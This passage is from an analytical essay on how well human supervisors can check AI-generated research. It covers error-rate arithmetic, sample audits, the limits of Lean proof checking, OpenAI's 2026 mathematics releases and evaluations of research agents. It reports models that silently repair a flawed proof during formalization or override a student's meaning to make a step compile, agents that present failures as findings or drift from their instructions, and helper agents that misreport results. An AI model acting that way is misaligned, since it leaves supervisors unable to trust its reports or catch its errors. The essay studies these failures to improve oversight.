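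Kane and Kimmelman apply the same formula to cancer research, treating the whole laboratory stage as a "diagnostic machine" that recommends hypotheses for clinical testing. They assume that 10% of the hypotheses are true and that 99% of those the machine rejects are false. Their higher estimate from the replication project is that 47% of the machine's recommendations are correct. In that case, it recommends 92% of true hypotheses and 12% of false ones, which makes it about as good as the check in the example above. Their lower estimate, which counts every abandoned replication as a failure, is 16%. The machine is then only 1.7 times as likely to recommend a true hypothesis as a false one.

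Automated review can be even weaker. Sakana's automated reviewer accepted 52% of papers that had been rejected. If a check passed wrong claims at that rate, only 45% of the claims it passed in the example would be correct, even if it passed every correct one.

### When the second check repeats the first

A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With the same accuracy as the first, it would pass 271 of the 285 correct claims and seven of the 70 wrong ones, so about 97% of the remaining claims would be correct. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it passes the same 355 claims and the figure stays at 80%. If half of the wrong claims that passed the first check also pass the second, the figure is about 89%.

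Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) did a similar calculation for repeated studies in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They considered a field with one true relationship for every ten false ones, in which a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true one. If at least three of ten independent studies are positive, the relationship is 90% likely to be true. This assumes unbiased studies, and they warn that replication needs full reporting, including negative results.

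Running more studies doesn't remove an error that they all share. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a field in which each study's estimate is the true effect plus chance error, plus a bias shared by every study that uses AI. As studies accumulate, the chance errors cancel out but the shared bias does not shrink. In fields that already had many studies, extra AI output added little knowledge, while the shared bias did real damage. The simulation shows that this can happen, but the size of the bias was an assumption.

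They also found a plausible source of shared bias. When they asked 26 language models for hypotheses based on recent papers, every model was less likely than the human scientists to propose that there was no effect. If models that check results share this bias, they may be less likely to flag a reported effect that doesn't exist, and adding another model would not help much.

### When hypotheses become cheap

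When the base rate of correct claims is low, even a good check can pass more wrong claims than correct ones. Suppose only 5% of the 1,000 claims are correct, and the check is as accurate as before. It passes about 48 of the 50 correct claims and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 33% of the passed claims are correct. To get back to 80%, the false pass rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.25%.

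Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this argument about medical research. He wrote the share of claimed findings that are true as:

(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

Here 1 − β is a study's power, the chance that it detects a real relationship, which corresponds to s. α is the chance of a significant result when there is no relationship, which corresponds to f. R is the ratio of true to false relationships among those researchers test, or p / (1 − p). Substituting these into his formula gives the one above.

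His example is a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and the usual 5% significance threshold, the study would find about six real associations and 5,000 false ones, so roughly one positive in 800 would be true. If bias leads researchers to also report as positive a tenth of the analyses that should have come out negative, the share of true findings falls by almost two thirds.

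The paper's title claim is disputed. In a response under the same title, Goodman and Greenland (2007) called the argument partly circular, because its model assumes that studies provide little evidence, which leads to the conclusion that they prove little. Ioannidis (2007) answered that the share of true findings in his examples ranged from 0.1% for some designs to 85% for others. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that the model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, when real effects come in all sizes. These objections are good reasons to distrust any single figure for medicine as a whole, but they don't affect the arithmetic. Goodman and Greenland also accept that more claims are false than many people suspect.

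One of Ioannidis's corollaries is that the more relationships a field tests, and the less carefully it selects them, the smaller the share of its findings that are true. An agent that can generate thousands of ideas in an afternoon lacks the strong reason to choose well that a scientist has when testing an idea takes a year. Suppose the agent replaces 1,000 claims at a 30% base rate with 10,000 claims at 5%. The check now passes 475 correct claims instead of 285, but it also passes 950 wrong ones instead of 70. There are more true findings than before, but it is harder to tell which they are. An agent that could rank its own ideas well could avoid this by submitting only the best, which would keep the base rate up.

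Making results easier to generate can also raise the false pass rate. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that people have long treated convincing results as probably true, which worked because convincing results were hard to produce. Generative models can produce them whether or not the claim is true. Once wrong results pass as often as right ones, s equals f and the formula reduces to p, so a pass gives no information about whether a result is right. Repeated attempts also raise the false pass rate. If a wrong result has a one in 50 chance of looking convincing in a single analysis, an agent that tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best has about a one in three chance of finding a convincing one.

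Researchers measure the false pass rate by running the entire procedure, including the choice of the best result, on data that they know lacks the effect and counting how often it still produces a convincing result. A supervisor could do the same before trusting any check.

Better tests cost money, and generating ideas more cheaply doesn't lower that cost. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects that without new investment, the backlog will move to laboratory testing. Checking written arguments also takes work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) observes that an author writes an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

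### Auditing a sample

A supervisor who can't read every result can still estimate how many are wrong by checking a random sample. Suppose she checks 300 results and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 good results would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so a limit of 0.1% would take 3,000 results without an error.

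The number of results an auditor needs to check hardly depends on how many there are, as long as there are many more than 300. A sample of 300 is as informative about a million results as about 10,000. This partly answers the worry that auditors can't keep up with the agents' output. Auditors can also spot bad systems quickly. If 20% of the results are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the first 20 checked is only about 1%.

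The calculation assumes that the auditor would notice every error. If she notices only half of them, a clean audit puts the limit at about 2%, and if she notices one in ten, at about 10%. The sample must also be random, so that the agent can't choose which results she sees. The limit applies only to the work she sampled from, so a new model or a new kind of question needs a new audit. A good average can also hide one type of project that usually goes wrong.

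An audit of a sample measures the error rate but leaves most errors uncorrected. If 1% of 10,000 results are wrong, nearly all of the 100 errors will fall outside a sample of 300. Checking that sample at two hours per result would take 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks, which may be reasonable for computer code. In cancer biology, where a funded team completed only 50 of 193 planned experiments, an audit by 300 replications is not feasible. The auditor would have to read records and data instead, and would miss errors that only a new experiment could reveal.

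### Reviewing time against the cost of an error

The expected benefit of reviewing a result is the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices the error, times the harm the error would do if it got through. Review is worthwhile when this benefit exceeds the value of the reviewer's time.

No single error rate is good enough for all of science, because the losses that review can prevent differ so much between claims. The figures in the following two examples are invented. A screening hit is a compound that looks active in a first automated test of thousands. If 20% of hits are wrong, a reviewer notices half of the errors, and each wrong hit wastes a $200 follow-up test, then a review saves $20 on average. That wouldn't pay for half an hour of an expert's time, so it makes more sense to run the follow-up test on every hit. The second example is a claim that a drug is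 ready for a clinical trial costing $10 million. Even if only 3% of such claims are wrong and the reviewer notices half of the errors, each review saves $150,000 on average, which would pay for weeks of work, and this leaves out the harm to patients.

Strict checks also reject correct results. Kane and Kimmelman point out that clinical trials can filter out ineffective treatments but can't recover a good one that nobody put forward. The loss may last longest in neglected diseases, where no rival laboratory is likely to pick up the idea. At the screening stage, a supervisor therefore wants a check that rarely rejects a correct result. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies this principle to fields where expert time is scarce. Its check tries to reject as many wrong results as possible while keeping the share of correct results it rejects below a low limit.

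For a clinical claim, the priority reverses. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with a 30% base rate, a stricter check might pass only 70% of the correct claims and 1% of the wrong ones. It would reject 90 correct claims, but 97% of those it passed would be right, up from 80%. Even then, Kane and Kimmelman want regulators, sponsors and ethics committees to expect a confirmatory replication of key laboratory studies, with the hypothesis and protocol registered in advance.

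## Mathematics and what a proof checker settles

Mathematics offers a supervisor the strongest check in research. A proof assistant is software that accepts a proof only if every logical step follows from stated axioms, so it almost never accepts an invalid proof. But it checks only whether the proof establishes a statement written in the assistant's own language. A supervisor also needs to know whether that statement matches the one in the paper, whether somebody had already proved it, and whether people can follow the argument.

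### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the recent work uses a proof assistant called Lean. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type of data in a programming language. It treats a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If an author applies that function to a proof of A, the result is a proof of B, and Lean only has to check that the function takes proofs of A and that the author has supplied one. Even a long proof breaks into small steps like this.

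People writing proofs in Lean rarely write out every step. They write short commands, which other parts of Lean expand into a complete proof object. A small program called the kernel checks this object against the theorem. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a commentary by the technology company noze on a set of OpenAI proofs, explains that the kernel's check does not depend on who wrote the proof. A model may have guessed, searched at random or followed a bad plan, but the kernel rejects the finished object if it contains a wrong step. For the same reason, bugs in the programs that expand the commands cannot get a wrong proof accepted. People have to trust only the kernel, which is small enough to inspect, and they can run a second kernel as a precaution. Proof assistants had confirmed the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture before language models could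 write proofs.

The kernel is therefore an independent check. It checks every step, so errors can't build up unnoticed, and a proof of 10,000 steps is about as reliable as one of ten.

### What the kernel leaves open

The kernel accepts axioms without proof. Lean's main library, Mathlib, uses three standard ones, but an author can declare more. If someone declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, the kernel would accept every theorem proved from it. A reader can detect this by running one command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

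An author can also leave a step unfinished by writing "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean gives a warning but lets later results rely on the unproved step. Authors can also use Lean's compiler for part of the verification, which requires the reader to trust much more code. These problems are easy to find too. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof, and noze found no added axioms, unfinished steps or compiler shortcuts in the ten main files.

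No command can check whether the formal statement means what the paper says. Part of the difficulty comes from Lean's conventions. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns values to cases that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Dividing by zero gives zero, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0.

The claim that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 is false in ordinary mathematics, but it is a theorem in Lean, where choosing x = 0 proves it because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The kernel is right to accept the proof, since the statement follows from that definition. The author made the mistake when translating the claim into Lean, by forgetting to require that x is not zero. Anyone who knows the convention can spot this mistake in a one-line statement, but it is much harder to spot inside a definition that the statement uses. *Faults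 in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of defective test problems for AI provers, refers readers to the Lean community's web page of such pitfalls.

Translation errors can happen without any odd convention. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. The faithful version says that a non-empty compact set contains a point where the function is at least as large as at every other point. One faulty version leaves out "non-empty", which makes the statement false because an empty set has no points, so it cannot be proved. Another reverses the order, saying that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since the same point can be chosen both times. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, and the reversed one would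 pass as a proved theorem.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a series of such errors from the development of an automatic verifier. One file that passed had defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as "True". After a rule against empty definitions was added, the next file had a correct definition but no theorem. A later one stated only half of the theorem. Each new rule let a different error through, because rules about the form of the code can't determine what it means.

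### How often the translation goes wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the problem by asking eight AI systems to translate the same 227 university-level statements into Lean. A translation counted as faithful only if it compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed, and two language models from different families agreed that it matched the original. For the researchers' own agent, 87.2% of the translations compiled but only 57.7% counted as faithful. Across the eight systems, the gap between these two rates ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The judges sometimes rejected faithful translations, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller. The agent's result is still concerning. It could use Lean's error messages to revise its translations, which raised the share that compiled, but nearly half of that gain consisted of translations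 judged unfaithful.

People make these mistakes as well. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand and reviewed the results. It then ran AI audits, which found mistakes in 11 translations. In seven other cases, the audits showed that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A larger public collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal statements by October 2026 and had accepted 511 corrections to translations.

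Reading the formal statement is still far less work than reading the proof. For OpenAI's August results, noze counted 12 formal statements to check, against 249 pages of argument. A careful reader must also follow the definitions behind those statements, but a supervisor could do this for every important result instead of auditing a sample. The *Annals* team's experience suggests that she should also use an AI auditor, although it may make some of the same errors as the model that wrote the statement.

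*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a large project in which agents formalized a theorem behind a major result in quantum computing. An early version of one lemma in the code assumed the existence of the object it was supposed to construct. Other mismatches between the code and the source paper came from errors in the paper's mathematics. Human supervisors decided in each case whether to correct the paper or the formalization, and agents then made the change.

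### Navier–Stokes and the proof people read

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one, as it did for the most famous of the new results. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI says its proof shows that such a flow can break down after a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model worked on the solution for about 88 hours, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17.

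Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. They point out that an AI system can produce a valid Lean proof without translating the written one. If the only test is that Lean accepts the result, the system may repair or replace any part of the argument. To demonstrate this, they gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and the proof compiled. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might think the original proof was sound.

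Bastounis and colleagues found two substantive differences between the written Navier–Stokes proof and the Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order, using four further derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. The second difference concerns a bound involving the fluid's pressure, where the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen himself thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

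That reply is plausible, and it leaves the main theorem intact. But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked the one that hardly anyone will read. A mathematician who builds on the paper's stronger lemma has no guarantee from Lean that it is true. A supervisor can rely on the formal proof for the conclusion, but the paper's intermediate results still need ordinary review.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't show how often real translations fail. *LeanSide* (2026) reports on a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for only 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones, where a reader most needs it to be faithful. In 12 cases, the system corrected a small mistake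 without flagging it because the step would not compile otherwise, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

### Yang–Mills and the announcement

A formal proof can also match the paper while the announcement claims something else. On 26 October, OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Physicists already use the theory very successfully, but nobody had made it mathematically rigorous. The Clay Institute's prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed the existence part. The Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it.

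In November the committee released the Lean code with a first assessment and then, after criticism of the secrecy, the manuscript. In assessing the pure Yang–Mills proof, the committee mostly checked whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims. Its assessments of two more elaborate theories in the manuscript were still highly incomplete.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects that OpenAI did not prove what it announced. The official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes existence proofs that rely on compactness alone. Such a proof shows that some of a sequence of approximations to the theory must approach a limit. It doesn't show what the limit is like, so the limit might lack the properties that physicists care about. Jaffe and Witten therefore require further results about the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit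 says that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind and that the company has established nothing comparable to a mass gap. He also rejects OpenAI's description of one of the other theories as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, because the theory OpenAI describes has no Higgs field.

If Woit is right, the public heard about a different theorem from the one proved, even if the Lean proof is flawless and the committee is correct that it matches the manuscript. Lean can't prevent this because the mismatch is between the theorem and the press release. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the problem as the field defines it, and for a problem like Yang–Mills, only a specialist can do that.

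### The 722 manuscripts

Most of OpenAI's recent mathematics has no formal proof. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, such as a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and that an average result took computing equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of those without one could contain errors.

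OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error the day after it released 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. That left 719, and no later report gives a lower number. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation among the changes.

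Reports conflict on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits an internal audit, while a later Infobae article, citing *Scientific American*, says outside experts detected the mistake behind the withdrawals. If the audit found it, the company published before finishing its own checks.

The withdrawal rate of 0.4%, or three manuscripts out of 722, is not the error rate, because it counts only errors that somebody had noticed, and a day is far too short for experts to read hundreds of research papers. It also leaves out faulty proofs that OpenAI could repair. Including the 14 revised manuscripts would raise the figure to 2.4%, though some of those revisions did not correct errors. The manuscripts also depend on one another, so one sign error caused all three withdrawals, and a mistake in a widely used lemma could have caused many more.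 The 722 manuscripts were also a selection. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes them as the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish.

Errors in the written proofs may be common. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision in every case. Mathematicians have long known that a flawed proof can lead to a true theorem, and this seems to happen with these models too. The error rate for proofs could therefore be very high while the rate for theorems is low, so a supervisor should ask which rate a reported figure describes.

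The same notes show that a review by a similar model can miss serious errors. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in algebra, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. This is one case from a set of showcase examples, so it doesn't show how often such reviews fail.

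OpenAI's August results, which all had Lean proofs, have a better record so far. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) collected the assessments available by early September. No confirmed error of substance remained in a main result. One apparent error arose because extracting text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol. The assessments differed in depth and covered some dependencies only partly, so this is weaker evidence than ten full reviews would be.

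An outside team could estimate the error rate in the October manuscripts by choosing 50 unformalized results at random and having experts read each proof in full. If the experts found no errors and had missed none, the team could put the rate below about 6% with 95% confidence. No expert review reported so far has done this. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors that may be serious, according to Infobae, but this is an informed guess, and a random sample would give a much better estimate.

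OpenAI has promised more formalizations, which could also reveal how many of the written proofs were wrong, but only if the company records every repair. If the model corrects mistakes without reporting them, as it did with the cubic expression, the formalizations will all succeed and the error rate will remain unknown.

### Correct but already known

Lean can't check whether a theorem is new. OpenAI made a public mistake about novelty in October 2025, when one of its managers, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website that tracks these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", The Decoder reported. His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and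 deleted most of the posts.

A more careful study followed in 2026, when Google DeepMind used its Gemini model on Bloom's list. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives a final count of 13 problems classified as addressed. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature. The model seemed to have solved the other five by itself for the first time, though a literature search can't completely rule out an earlier solution.

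Finding a forgotten solution is useful work, and much of AI's contribution to Erdős problems has been of this kind. *From Solvers to Research* counted entries in a public register, with data up to the end of June 2026, and found more cases of literature search, formalization and collaboration with people than of AI systems solving problems alone. Supervisors who report such results have to distinguish these categories, and they need people who know the literature to do so.

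### Unreadable proofs

Several mathematicians could not make sense of the October manuscripts. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

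If Lean has verified a theorem, a bad write-up makes it hard to learn from but does not make it doubtful. For most of the October results, though, the written argument is the only evidence. If an expert can't follow it, the result is in effect unchecked. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae. That order would also have given reviewers a reason to spend time on the text.

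OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and says it will pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand them. The company also promises better exposition in future releases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. People can improve the text. They prepared the August manuscripts with the model's help, as OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains, and edited one of the most prominent October papers for readability. Doing this for 372 families of results would be a large job, though, and people would again be doing work that the model was meant to take over.

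### Unreported failures and credit

When OpenAI published its ten August results, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that it had not said how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. With the October release, the company gave the total of about 4,000 but did not publish the failed problems. According to Infobae, Sutherland argues that it should, because "that's how open science works".

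The model produced publishable results for 372 families out of about 4,000 problems. The public release doesn't break down how it failed on the rest, which is the missing figure that would help a supervisor most. The model may have reported that it had no proof, or it may have written thousands of convincing but wrong proofs for people and software to weed out. A supervisor could work comfortably with a model that reports its failures, but supervising one that produces convincing wrong proofs would depend entirely on how well those people and software catch them.

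OpenAI also says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. It has not released the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat such claims "as unverified" until others can use the model and replicate the results, Engadget reports. OpenAI says it is working on releasing the model but has given no date. Outsiders can check a published proof without the model, but they can't check how much help the model had, which a laboratory would need to know before relying on it unsupervised.

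The angriest disputes have been over credit for earlier work. Infobae reports that after the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than 8,000 people signed a statement by mathematicians criticizing OpenAI for publishing before it had properly written up the proof and cited earlier research. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. ACS reports that OpenAI denied this. A Lean proof can't settle the matter, because it records which theorems a result depends on but not where the ideas came from.

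OpenAI has made some changes. It consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians before the October release, though the group stressed that it was not endorsing the results. The company has also promised better citations. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told reporters that the October papers he had looked at already cited other authors more fully.

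## How often computational findings by AI agents hold up

Computational research has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. A program can run without errors and still use the wrong data, test the wrong thing or support a weaker claim than the one in the paper. No published study seems to have checked a large random sample of agents' findings, so their overall error rate is unknown. Researchers have sent agents' papers to blind review, asked experts on the same question to grade them, checked reports one statement at a time, and scored agents on benchmark tasks. The results range from papers being rejected to agents outperforming experienced researchers, largely because these methods measure different things.

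### Blind peer review

Reviewers gave Sakana's successful workshop paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The agent had tried to make a neural network better at arithmetic expressions it had not seen before by penalizing large differences between the network's representations of successive symbols. The paper reported that the penalty didn't help and sometimes made learning worse.

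Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the bar was low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and they judged none of the agent's three papers good enough for the main conference. At a 70% acceptance rate, about two of three average papers would be accepted. One of the agent's papers was accepted, but with only three papers the difference could easily be luck. The faults they admit include undeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations, a lack of rigour, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations.

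The successful paper also had a more serious flaw than those its reviewers stressed. The reviewers mainly wanted a better reason to expect the penalty to work, and tests on other networks and data. When Sakana's team examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, because the program had drawn both sets at random and never removed duplicates. A model can score well on examples it was trained on by memorizing the answers, so the accuracy figures are unreliable. The paper's conclusion may still hold, because the overlap probably helped the network both with and without the penalty.

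Reviewers decide whether a paper seems sound and interesting enough to present, but they rarely rerun the experiments and often disagree. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that because generating papers is cheap, a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance and the developer submits 20, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A press release about an accepted paper would not show whether the agent's acceptance rate was 10% or 90%.

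Sakana avoided most of this problem by submitting to only one venue and reporting the two failures. But people had picked the three papers from a larger set of outputs, so the agent's overall success rate was probably below one in three. In 2025, the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, accepted a paper by Zochi, an agent built by Intology. This venue was harder to get into, though people helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers. Still, a supervisor needs to know the quality of a system's typical output, and one acceptance is evidence only of what it can do at its best.

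### Grading by experts on the same question

Kirgis and colleagues developed a test they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main research question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer. The paper's answer is not online or in the agent's training data, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

They tried this with questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is working with data unlike the data it started from. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model credit, further credit for graphics processors, and web access.

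The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the tables paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). They found the writing dense, the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, and the conclusions unsupported by the evidence.

The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to regenerate their results. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but the agents did the technical work themselves. This surprised the team's collaborators, because nine of the eleven who answered the question had predicted, before seeing any results, that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

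The agents' research judgment was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' initial ones, but the agents tested them on small datasets, many of which were synthetic or chosen by hand, and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left to design better tests, but it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Each failed test may have been reported correctly, in which case a supervisor who reran the code would not have found the error, which was drawing a general conclusion from a few failures.

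Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, and presented weak negative findings as substantial ones.
- They responded to criticism unimaginatively, by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
- They made small corrections but never abandoned a failing approach and started again.
- They managed their resources badly. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credit unspent.
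- They gradually stopped following instructions. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The team found no significant attempt to misrepresent data or experiments. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each error before it reached the final draft. The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. However, both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether that reviewer would have recognized a good one.

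To find out whether the model or its software had caused the failure, the team repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding agent. The new agent failed in much the same way, but it used up its credit in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset to work with, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial ones.

Two questions are a very small sample, and only one was repeated with a second model. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to present failures as findings. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. Bias alone is unlikely to explain scores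 this low, but the scores are not error rates, because the graders also judged originality, clarity and importance. A paper can fail on all three without containing a false statement.

### Checking a report statement by statement

An audit of Kosmos, a system built by Edison Scientific, comes closer to measuring an error rate. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal, and it works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then produces reports that link every statement to the code or paper behind it.

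Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Expert scientists tested each statement with their own analysis or a literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had used. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The published percentages for each kind of statement fit these counts:

| Kind of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
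|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

Each discovery that Kosmos reports rests on about 25 claims, so at this rate about five would be wrong. Interpretations are the least accurate claims, and they are also what most readers would remember. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

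One Kosmos project shows how a correct analysis can lead to a doubtful interpretation. Its developers gave it unpublished measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, a state that protects the brain from injury. Kosmos identified the same main change as the human team, increased recycling of the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals matched theirs almost exactly. It then claimed to have ruled out another explanation, that the cells were making more of these building blocks from scratch. As Mitchener and colleagues themselves acknowledge, the data couldn't support that conclusion, because they showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it.

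They suspect the interpretations fail so often because Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically important. Independent evaluators also found that it tends to overstate its claims. A supervisor could therefore trust its calculations more than its interpretations, though about one calculation in seven was also wrong.

The audit mostly tested reproduction rather than replication, but the team did check a few discoveries against new data. Kosmos had proposed that certain neurons become vulnerable with age because a family of genes that maintain the cell membrane becomes less active in them. Another research group's mouse data showed the same decline, though weaker. That is better evidence for the finding than the audit could provide. But the team chose which discoveries to present, so these successes don't show how often Kosmos's findings replicate.

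### Tasks with a measurable goal

Agents do much better when they can measure their success with a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project from Anthropic and its fellows programme in which agents tried to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The ten behaviours included deception, flattery and unjustified confidence. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour and received a score.

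The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

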